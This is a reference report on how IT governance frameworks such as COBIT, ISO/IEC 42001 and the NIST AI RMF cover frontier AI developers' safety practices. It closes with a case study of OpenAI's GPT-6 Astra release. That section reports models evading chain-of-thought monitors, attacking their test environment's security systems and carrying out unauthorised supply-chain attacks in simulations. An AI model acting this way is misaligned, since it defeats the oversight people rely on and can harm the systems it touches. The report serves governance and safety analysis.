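# How Well IT Governance Frameworks Cover the Safety Practices of Frontier AI Developers

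## What IT governance frameworks ask for and what frontier developers do

An IT governance framework is a published set of objectives, processes or controls that an organisation uses to direct and check its use of technology. Banks, hospitals and software companies have used such frameworks for decades, and auditors use them to check whether a company does what it claims. Two frameworks written for artificial intelligence have appeared since 2023. Over roughly the same period, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have built their own safety practices aimed at severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks and these practices developed largely separately. Buyers and lawmakers now treat conformity with a framework as a sign that a developer is careful, so it matters how far the frameworks cover the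 practices.

### Controls, objectives and management systems

A control is a defined measure that an organisation operates to reduce a risk and can show evidence of. A locked server room counts as a control if somebody keeps the entry log. A control objective is the result that one or more controls should achieve, such as allowing only authorised staff to reach the servers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls under nine control objectives in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

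A management system is a company's standing arrangement of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections for deciding which controls it needs and checking whether they work. A management system standard specifies how the company must run this arrangement but leaves most of the targets to the company. ISO/IEC 42001, one such standard, leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law, as Dhiman points out, so two companies that accept very different levels of risk can hold the same certificate.

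The instruments also differ in who checks or enforces them. Voluntary guidance comes from a public or professional body, and a company can say that it follows the guidance without anyone checking. With a certifiable standard, an accredited certification body audits the company and certifies that its management system meets the requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically runs for three years, with a surveillance audit each year. For an attestation report, an independent accountant examines the controls that a company's management has described and gives an opinion on them instead of a certificate. Customers can read in the report what the accountant tested and where a control failed. A law is mandatory, and a state can punish a company that breaches it. Dhiman warns that the popular tables matching instruments to one another clause by clause make guidance, standards and laws look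 interchangeable.

### Five frameworks

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, publishes COBIT, a framework for governing information and technology across a whole enterprise. ISACA also recommends COBIT for AI, saying that it ties AI projects to business goals, gives each project an owner and keeps risk assessment going throughout a system's life.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI, so both a frontier developer and a firm that buys a chatbot can seek certification.

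The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance on finding, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST does not certify anyone against it. A July 2024 companion document adds more than two hundred suggested actions for generative AI.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires a management system for information security, and accredited bodies certify companies against it. It lists reference controls for areas such as access rights and logging, and each company chooses among them based on its own risk assessment.

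SOC 2 is an attestation report in which an accounting firm assesses an organization's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the fuller form, Type 2, also covers how the controls worked over a period of months.

### Five practices of frontier developers

Many of a frontier developer's safety practices resemble those of any software company. Five practices bear most directly on severe harm, and all five frameworks are assessed against them.

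A **capability evaluation** tests what a model can do, especially what harm it could enable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities, compares twelve developers' policies and finds that most cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For biology, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and tested how well the model automated the work of acquiring a pathogen. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. Seven of the twelve policies commit to this. In ISO standards, the similar term "risk evaluation" instead means comparing an analysed risk with preset criteria to decide whether it is acceptable.

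Many models have no published safety evaluations. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results out by launch. The companies may have tested more in private.

**Release decisions** determine whether a model is released, to whom and with which safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' policies with ISO's risk management standards and found that developers usually assign these decisions to a named person or group. Anthropic assigns them to a Responsible Scaling Officer together with the chief executive, and OpenAI to a Safety Advisory Group. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies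 and conditions for halting development in eight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an outside panel grades companies. In July, the index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. It also recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

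**Containment** means keeping a model within its permitted systems and powers while staff test it or use it in-house, before any customer sees it. METR's December 2025 list of nine common elements does not list it separately. That gap has become more conspicuous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have since exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, already addresses part of the problem. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

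**Protection of model weights** keeps others from copying the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and can train its safeguards away. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has undone techniques for removing harmful knowledge from models whose weights developers had published. Of METR's twelve policies, all but Naver's contain measures against theft. But written measures may achieve little in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments in which companies did worst on weight security.

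**Incident reporting** means telling management, other developers or a government when a model causes serious harm or comes close to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft's policy uses the same channel for reporting serious incidents as for reporting broken rules, while Anthropic's refers to separate procedures. They found no explicit counterpart in ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, or in ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. California's SB 53 now requires developers to report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The industry is still working out the details, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on incident reporting and response from May 2026.

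### Frontier safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers write these practices down in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer says it will apply stated safeguards or stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the 2025 version that METR reproduces, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI tests for that ability and commits to withholding a model that has it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to applying appropriate security controls during development. At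 the "Critical" threshold, for instance when a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A single test result can therefore determine whether OpenAI releases a model, how it protects the weights and how it handles the model internally. Incident reporting depends less on the thresholds, because an incident can involve a model that has not reached any of them.

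A threshold corresponds to what ISO calls a risk criterion, which an organisation uses to judge how significant a risk is. Ziosi and colleagues accept the parallel but find that developers often don't explain why they set a threshold at a particular level or how a given capability translates into the severity and likelihood of harm, both of which the standards would call for. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) more bluntly describes the thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

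The latest count, in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026), found that twelve companies have published such a framework. METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled during 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and seems not to have changed since. Twenty companies have signed the commitments from the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which include a promise to publish a framework, so a fair number have not kept that promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework. The twelve frameworks also differ in content. METR found thresholds in only nine of them, not in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, although Zhu describes thresholds as a feature of every framework.

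Developers' policies also change quickly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has reached version 3.4, the ninth version since September 2023 listed in METR's *Published company policies*. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. Still, anyone who maps a framework to a developer's policy has to specify which version they mean.

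### Three levels of coverage

Saying that a framework "covers" a practice can mean different things, so this reference defines three levels of coverage, which do not come from any standard. A framework covers a practice *in name* if someone could file the practice under one of its entries. It covers the practice *in substance* if the entry requires what the practice does, and *in test* if an auditor could fail the developer for not doing it.

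Suppose a payments company requires a second engineer to read and approve every software change before it reaches the live system. A framework that tells organisations to "manage changes to systems" covers this rule only in name, because a company whose engineers announce their changes in a chat channel without waiting for approval would also comply. A framework covers the rule in substance if it requires someone other than the author to approve each change before it goes live.

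Coverage in test requires an auditor who can check evidence that a practice was followed. The auditor might pick 25 changes from the deployment log, ask for the approval record of each, find that two have none, and report the failure. Voluntary guidance can call for the same approval but doesn't provide this coverage by itself, because nobody issues a verdict on whether a company follows it. A management system standard can provide it indirectly. The standard may contain little about approvals, but the auditor can still fail a company that wrote the two-engineer rule into its own procedures and then ignored it. The same company would have passed if it had written a weaker rule.

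The same gap exists for frontier models. An entry that calls for "testing before release" covers both a check that the login page loads and a months-long study of whether a model helps novices handle pathogens.

### Who relies on the frameworks

Dhiman reports that US agencies and purchasers increasingly expect the NIST framework as a baseline, and that ISO/IEC 42001 has become the usual certification for demonstrating mature AI governance. Anthropic is one developer that advertises its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

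Legislators have gone further and written frameworks into law. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national standards and industry-consensus best practices, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's summary, *SB 53*. Ziosi explains in the Carnegie report that the law relies on companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise and because AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong. In return, it gives government bodies the means to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Officials need criteria to verify developers' claims, and IT governance frameworks provide criteria that auditors already know how to use.

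## How one framework is mapped onto another: the NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

A company that follows the AI RMF and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to determine how much of its existing work will count. It usually starts with a crosswalk, a table that links the elements of one framework to those of another. NIST hosts a crosswalk between these two frameworks. The left column lists the 72 outcomes of the AI RMF, which NIST calls subcategories, and the right column lists clause numbers and titles from the ISO standard.

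NIST publishes the crosswalk but did not write it, and its *Crosswalk Documents* page lists Microsoft as the provider. According to that page, a listing does not imply endorsement of the other document or comprehensive coverage in either direction. NIST staff review each submission, but the posting rules require accuracy only in how a crosswalk reflects the AI RMF, not in how it reflects the ISO standard.

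Microsoft worked from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, as the heading "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001" shows. ISO normally makes only editorial corrections after that stage, so the clauses probably changed little before publication in December 2023. The table still has the draft's name in its heading almost three years later. But for ISO/IEC 23894, the US standards committee INCITS supplied a revised crosswalk in August 2025, and NIST marked the draft-based one as superseded.

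### What a row contains

Govern 1.3 in the AI RMF calls for processes to decide how much risk management an organisation needs, given how much risk it tolerates. Microsoft mapped it to three ISO/IEC 42001 clauses: 6.1.1 (general), 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment). The row doesn't explain the link, or state whether a company needs all three clauses or just one, or whether meeting them is enough to achieve Govern 1.3. For example, a company that puts every model through the same short questionnaire has a risk assessment of a kind, but it may never have decided which models deserve more scrutiny, which is the point of Govern 1.3. To find out whether an ISO auditor would object, the company would have to read the standard.

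Manage 1.1, which is a determination of whether a system's development or deployment should proceed, is the outcome closest to a frontier developer's release decision. Microsoft listed entries for it on responsible use, intended use, and responsible design, and listed verification and validation twice. It left out the entry titled "AI system deployment", though it put that entry beside Measure 2.5, which concerns whether a system is valid and reliable.

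Under Manage 4.3, an organisation should communicate incidents and errors to the people they affect. Microsoft's mapping for this outcome is odder, because it leaves out the ISO/IEC 42001 entry called "Communication of incidents" (B.8.4). Microsoft did list that entry beside Measure 2.1, which is about documenting test sets and testing tools. Anyone who looks up incident reporting under Manage 4.3 will therefore miss B.8.4.

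The table also has smaller errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different clauses, and entry B.2.2 is labeled "AI policy" in most places but "Customers" in one. Each error does little harm, but they suggest that nobody proofread the table closely.

Each of the 72 outcomes has at least one entry beside it. The entries that begin with B come from the standard's guidance on its 38 controls, and the guidance for each control appears somewhere in the right column. Counting links would therefore give 100% coverage in both directions. But some links are weak evidence of coverage. The entry on operation and monitoring, for example, appears in 15 rows and is the only one beside Govern 1.7, on decommissioning systems safely. To show that coverage is more than nominal, a mapper would need to record what the two texts have in common.

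### Recording the kind of relationship

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for mapping one document onto another in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They observe that many existing mappings do not explain how the linked items are related, so users have to read both documents anyway. The method is for experts who submit mappings of security and privacy publications to a central catalogue, NIST's Online Informative References programme. The AI RMF crosswalks are on a separate page with looser rules.

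A mapper starts by writing down the use case, which covers who will use the mapping and why, what types of element it links, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is. Scarfone and colleagues advise against recording every tenuous connection, because a mapping with too many links loses its value. The ISO/IEC 42001 table has no stated use case, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft meant to list only the closest clauses or every related one.

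The mapper then chooses a style. A *concept crosswalk* records only that two elements are related, as the ISO/IEC 42001 table does. A *supportive* mapping records how one element helps achieve another, for instance as one possible way to do it, a necessary part, or a prerequisite. A *structural* mapping records the parent and child levels of a hierarchy, usually within a single document. A *set theory* mapping treats each element as a set of content and records how much the sets overlap. If none of these fits, the mapper can propose a custom style.

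Set theory mapping has five possible relationships between an element A and an element B:

- *Equal*: A and B have the same content, though perhaps in different words (A = B).
- *Subset of*: B contains everything in A and more (A ⊂ B).
- *Superset of*: A contains everything in B and more (A ⊃ B).
- *Intersects with*: A and B share some content, and each has content that the other lacks.
- *No relationship*: A and B share nothing (A ∩ B = ∅).

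The mapper must also record a rationale, meaning the sense in which the elements match. The rationale is *syntactic* if the mapper compares the elements' wording, *semantic* if the mapper compares their meaning, and *functional* if the mapper compares the results of carrying them out. The choice of rationale can change the recorded relationship. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a sentence about managing the identities and credentials of "users", and its Privacy Framework has an almost identical one about "individuals". The two sentences only intersect on a syntactic rationale, because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are equal on a semantic one if both words refer to the same people.

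Finally, the mapper writes down why each pair is linked. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a representative sample early, to limit individual bias and inconsistency.

The weak spot is the "intersects with" label, which applies equally to two elements that share one minor duty out of twenty and two that share nineteen. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set theory style mainly where few pairs have this relationship. They also point out that software can't automatically convert such a link into a supportive one, since the label doesn't record the nature of the overlap.

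### A set theory mapping of COBIT

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a large catalogue of security controls whose publisher maps many other frameworks to it. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) Control Objectives for Information and Related Technologies* (2026) applies the NIST method to COBIT 2019. These are its rows for the three COBIT practices on governing risk:

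| COBIT 2019 practice | Relationship | SCF control | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM03.01 Evaluate risk management | Subset of | RSK-01 Risk management program | 10 |
| EDM03.01 Evaluate risk management | Intersects with | PRM-04 Security, compliance and resilience in project management | 8 |
| EDM03.02 Direct risk management | Subset of | RSK-01 Risk management program | 10 |
| EDM03.03 Monitor risk management | Intersects with | RSK-01 Risk management program | 8 |

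The rationale in all four rows is functional. This is a clear improvement on a two-column table because a reader can disagree with it. "Subset of" in the third row means that RSK-01 contains everything in EDM03.02. COBIT's text for EDM03.02 includes assurance that actual risk does not exceed the board's risk appetite. RSK-01 only calls for mechanisms to facilitate strategic, operational and tactical risk management controls, and mentions neither a board nor an appetite. Arguably, a working risk programme would deal with both. But a company could also run a programme that fits RSK-01 without any limit from its board, in which case "intersects with" would be the better label. The publisher gives no written reason beside the row that would settle which label fits.

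The publisher added the strength score, which is not part of NIST IR 8477. Throughout COBIT's governance practices, every "subset of" relationship gets a 10 and every "intersects with" relationship gets an 8, so the score there adds no information beyond the label.

### Counting overlap

An invented example shows how much a percentage can convey. Suppose a developer's practice for testing dangerous capabilities has eight requirements. Staff must write a test plan, remove the model's safeguards before the test, give the model tools, compare the results with a preset threshold, bring in outside experts, repeat the test after further training, record the results, and report them to someone who can stop the release. A clause in a standard has five requirements: write a test plan, record the results, name a person responsible for testing, use data that resemble normal use, and keep the records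 for three years. Both require a written test plan and a record of the results.

- Share of the practice that the clause contains: 2 ÷ 8 = 25%
- Share of the clause that the practice contains: 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

A compliance manager can use the 40% figure to see how much of the clause the company already meets, but the 25% figure is the one that shows how far the standard covers the safety practice. A tool that only counts links reports the practice as mapped because it has a link to the clause.

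Even the 25% figure should be treated with caution, because it gives every requirement the same weight and the six that the clause lacks include everything that makes the test demanding. The figure also depends on how finely the mapper divides the text. If the mapper splits "record the results" into recording prompts, scores and tools, the practice has ten requirements and shares four of them with the clause. Coverage then rises from 25% to 40%, although neither document has changed.

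Chains of mappings introduce a further error. Suppose a second standard has a clause that requires only a named person responsible for testing and an annual testing budget. This clause overlaps with the five-requirement clause on the named person, but it shares nothing with the developer's practice, even though the practice also overlaps with the five-requirement clause. In general, if A overlaps B and B overlaps C, it does not follow that A overlaps C, because the two overlaps can lie in different parts of B. However, if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C.

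The publisher of the Secure Controls Framework (SCF) maps both COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 to the SCF's controls, the latter in *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026). Together, these mappings do not reliably show how COBIT relates to ISO/IEC 42001, because even two elements that are both subsets of one SCF control may have little in common. In the COBIT mapping, for example, setting a target mix of investments and adopting principles for resource management are both subsets of the same control, each with a strength of 10. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that, in supportive mappings, A may support B in a different way from how B supports C.

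Chains can still serve as a check. In *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests comparing a language model's direct mapping with one derived from published crosswalks, including by chaining them through an intermediate framework. A mismatch is a reason to look more closely, though the error may be in the chain.

### The percentages that mapping tools publish

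Several websites offer a single coverage figure for a pair of frameworks. The figures differ because the websites count different things, and none of the figures measures how safe a company is.

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* rates how well SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, covers each part of the AI standard. It puts average coverage at 53.0% across 37 clauses, with none fully covered and eight in the weakest band. Each clause has a rationale and a list of gaps, so readers can check the judgement. The site describes the weights as informed estimates.

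A more serious problem is that several clause titles on this site do not match those in the NIST-hosted crosswalk. Clause 9.4 is "Restriction of AI system autonomy" on the site and "Intended use of the AI system" in the crosswalk. Clause 2.3 is "AI roles and responsibilities" on the site and "Alignment with other organizational policies" in the crosswalk. Editorial changes to a final draft probably don't explain differences this large. Someone looking for a clause on containing a model under test could rely on the site's title for 9.4 and conclude that the standard has a requirement it may not have.

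The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* page shows 16% for the same two documents, but this figure runs in the other direction and uses a different method. The 16% is the share of SP 800-53 controls with at least one candidate link to ISO/IEC 42001, before anyone has reviewed the links. The vendor separately calculates how many ISO/IEC 42001 controls a company's evidence would satisfy after review, and explains that this number and the 16% are not meant to agree. So 53% and 16% don't contradict each other, and averaging them would be meaningless.

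The vendor's figures for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 depend heavily on the direction of the mapping. The Art of Service reports 1% coverage from the AI RMF to the ISO standard. Its *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 vs NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* gives 33% in the other direction, or 11 of 33 controls. The same page also shows "32 controls mapped" and one gap, but 22 gaps a few lines later. The tool probably got the figure of one gap by subtracting the number of links, 32, from the number of controls, 33. The Art of Service's *COBIT 2019 vs ISO/IEC 23894:2023* has the same pattern. A single COBIT practice has three links, and the page shows both 65 gaps (68 minus three) and 67 (68 minus one).

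To its credit, the vendor, The Art of Service, describes some of its own failures. It withdrew 72 crosswalks that rested on one automated process and judged every link again. One error involved a criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" in C5, a German cloud security standard. The criterion requires the provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data, but eight frameworks had been mapped to it as if it restricted access.

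Review can remove many of the candidate links between two frameworks. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 ISO 27001:2022* reports that the vendor's reviewers rejected 170 of 342 candidate links from SP 800-53 to ISO/IEC 27001. The vendor's *ISO 27001:2022 NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* reports that they rejected 342 of 536 in the opposite direction. The vendor is describing its own product, but if reviewers reject about half or more of the candidates, a percentage based on unreviewed links deserves very little trust.

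### Whether mappers agree

If two competent people map the same pair of documents, how similar are their results? The best figures come from a neighbouring task. For *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), two security researchers, one with seven years of experience and one with four, independently compared the written policies of two organisations with 1,007 controls. They marked each control as fully covered, partially covered or not covered. The paper measures their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

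κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers reached 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other, which is commonly considered substantial agreement. Still, if each researcher used the three labels about as often as they occur in the final results, they disagreed on roughly 140 controls for the first organisation and 175 for the second. The paper attributes disagreements to the line between full and partial coverage, for instance where a policy meets the intent of a control but omits some element of governance. Mapping one framework to another requires the same judgement, which is probably harder to make because both texts are general.

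There is less evidence on mappings between frameworks. *AppSec Core* (2026) presents a model of secure software development that one curator mapped to outside sources. To test the links, the paper compares 138 pairs at the same level of detail with a baseline that shuffles the outside items within each source. Agreement was well above chance, so the links are informative. The curator's links also matched an outside reference far better than links based on similarity did. But the paper states that it has had no independent expert review and has not measured agreement between raters.

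Language models can easily produce candidate links between standards, so checking those links becomes more important. *AspisAI* (2026) describes a system in which a language model may propose links and fixed rules decide which to accept. A link is accepted only if both requirements exist, the type of relationship is permitted, and the link is consistent with NIST's own published references. These rules catch invented clause numbers, but they also treat any link that conflicts with NIST's references as a probable hallucination, even if the link is good. A new type of framework, such as a developer's safety policy, has no official references to check links against. The paper demonstrates its framework on a single fictional electricity company with synthetic evidence, which is too little to support a general conclusion.

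Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that when analysts agree with a model but not with published crosswalks, groupthink may be the cause. None of these studies had two people independently map the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, so they don't show how much of Microsoft's table a second mapper would reproduce.

### What an accurate mapping can still hide

Some of the difficulty would remain even if mappers were reliable. Dhiman bases his warning about clause-by-clause tables on a comparison of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The three differ in their legal status, what they govern and their concept of risk, and the tables hide those differences.

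An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that any particular AI system meets the Act. Once the EU has adopted harmonised standards, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to conform. Until then, in Dhiman's view, treating the certificate as proof of compliance is a category error that can expose a company to liability.

The instruments also govern different things. The Act covers AI systems and the companies that provide or use them, the AI RMF covers risk management over a system's life, and the ISO standard covers the organisation. Manage 1.1, for example, calls for a decision about one system, while several of the entries beside it concern the organisation's processes and objectives. A developer can maintain an orderly process for responsible design without ever deciding to stop a particular model.

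The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by listing uses in advance. Under the AI RMF, organisations measure risk in context, and under the ISO standard they assess and reduce it over time. A bank's credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk under the Act even if the bank's own measurements find little risk left. Dhiman recommends recording the result under each framework separately. Capability thresholds differ from all three approaches, since a model can trigger safeguards because of what it can do, before anyone has estimated how likely the harm is.

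The legal objection is weaker for a mapping between only the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, because both are voluntary. The mismatch between a decision about a model and a process in an organisation remains, and it is directly relevant to release decisions and capability evaluations.

Dhiman himself argues that crosswalks save work. He proposes a single register that links each control to every instrument it serves. A company with a system that prioritises medical scans could then do one risk exercise and use the results for the Act, the AI RMF and the ISO impact assessment. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* similarly argues that thousands of organisations build the same crosswalks separately and get slightly different results. It offers 8,604 mappings for free.

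The saving in duplicate work is plausible, but neither source has measured it. Dhiman's model is conceptual, and he leaves testing the saving to future research. He also accepts that all three instruments only partially address general-purpose and agentic systems, so a frontier developer would probably have less to reuse, and gain less from a shared register, than a bank with a credit-scoring model.

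## COBIT 2019 and OpenAI's release decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

A release decision is a hard test for a framework built around company processes, because it concerns one model on one date. COBIT is a natural place to start because it deals mainly with who in a company makes which decisions and what information they use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and shelved the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month.

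### How COBIT 2019 works

COBIT applies to any technology that a company uses to reach its goals, according to ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* (2018), so it can include an AI model that the company trains and sells. The framework has 40 objectives, each tied to one process, in five domains:

- *Evaluate, Direct and Monitor* (EDM, 5 objectives): the governing body weighs strategic options, directs senior management and checks the results.
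- *Align, Plan and Organize* (APO, 14 objectives): managers set the strategy and organisation for technology, including budgets, suppliers and risk.
- *Build, Acquire and Implement* (BAI, 11 objectives): staff define, build or buy systems and bring them into use.
- *Deliver, Service and Support* (DSS, 6 objectives): staff run the services and handle security and incidents.
- *Monitor, Evaluate and Assess* (MEA, 4 objectives): the company checks its performance, internal controls and legal compliance.

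The EDM domain covers governance, which in most companies is the board's job. The other four domains cover management, which the chief executive leads within the direction the board sets. Under EDM03, for example, the board considers how much technology risk the company should bear, while under APO12 managers find and reduce individual risks. Each objective also has a responsibility chart that shows which roles are accountable for each practice and which carry it out.

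ISACA lets companies prioritize some of the 40 objectives over others. The *COBIT 2019 Design Guide* (2018) lists eleven design factors that a company uses to tailor the framework, including its strategy, size, risk profile and compliance requirements. For example, a company rates its compliance requirements as High, Normal or Low, and ISACA assigns numeric scores to the answers. The scores help determine which objectives get priority and how well the related processes should work. Because the company supplies the answers, a developer that considers itself lightly regulated will get a lighter governance system.

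COBIT 2019's risk profile is dated. The five example scenarios in its "unauthorized actions" category all involve altering or misconfiguring software. None involves software that exceeds its instructions, the fault OpenAI later found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

COBIT rates each process at a capability level from 0 to 5. "Capability" means how well the process works, not what an AI model can do. At level 0 the company lacks any basic capability. At level 1 it performs an incomplete and not very organised set of activities, and at level 2 it performs a basic but complete set. At level 3 the process is well defined, at level 4 the company measures the process's performance in numbers, and at level 5 it also pursues continuous improvement.

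A high capability level is little evidence that a particular decision was right. A developer could run a level 5 release process that meets every target for speed and reliability, and still release a dangerous model. ISACA acknowledges this limit. COBIT describes which decisions about technology a company should take, how, and by whom, but does not prescribe what those decisions should be.

Companies choose their own COBIT objectives and target levels, which also limits the coverage the framework can provide. Auditors can build a review from COBIT, as the *Design Guide* suggests, but they check the company against those choices. No accredited body certifies companies against the framework. COBIT on its own can therefore cover a safety practice in name or in substance, but not in test.

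### ISACA's guidance on AI

ISACA's 2025 announcement on using COBIT for AI addresses companies that use AI to streamline operations, make decisions and serve customers. ISACA promises that COBIT will help them avoid wasting data, staff and infrastructure and get the highest return on their investment. It recommends spotting new risks early to minimise disruptions. It also wants companies to collect feedback from stakeholders in "various departments", which means people inside the company.

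The announcement does not cover training a frontier model, testing it for dangerous capabilities or deciding whether it is safe to release. A frontier developer could still apply the advice to its own use of AI, such as OpenAI's staff using Astra models as coding agents, but this would leave out the release decision, which matters most to everyone outside the company.

ISACA has also published an AI audit toolkit and a white paper on COBIT, and it created two credentials, Advanced in AI Audit and Advanced in AI Security Management. An auditor who holds one may be better able to question a developer's test results, but the credentials place no new requirements on developers.

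### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level under the company's Preparedness Framework if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
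- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

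By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to declare the Critical level, which it had never done before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

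OpenAI based its case for releasing the model anyway on safeguards against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

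OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to widen access later for defensive work.

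OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes succeeded in evading those monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. This contrasts with OpenAI's result of zero attempts, although the two tests put the model in different situations.

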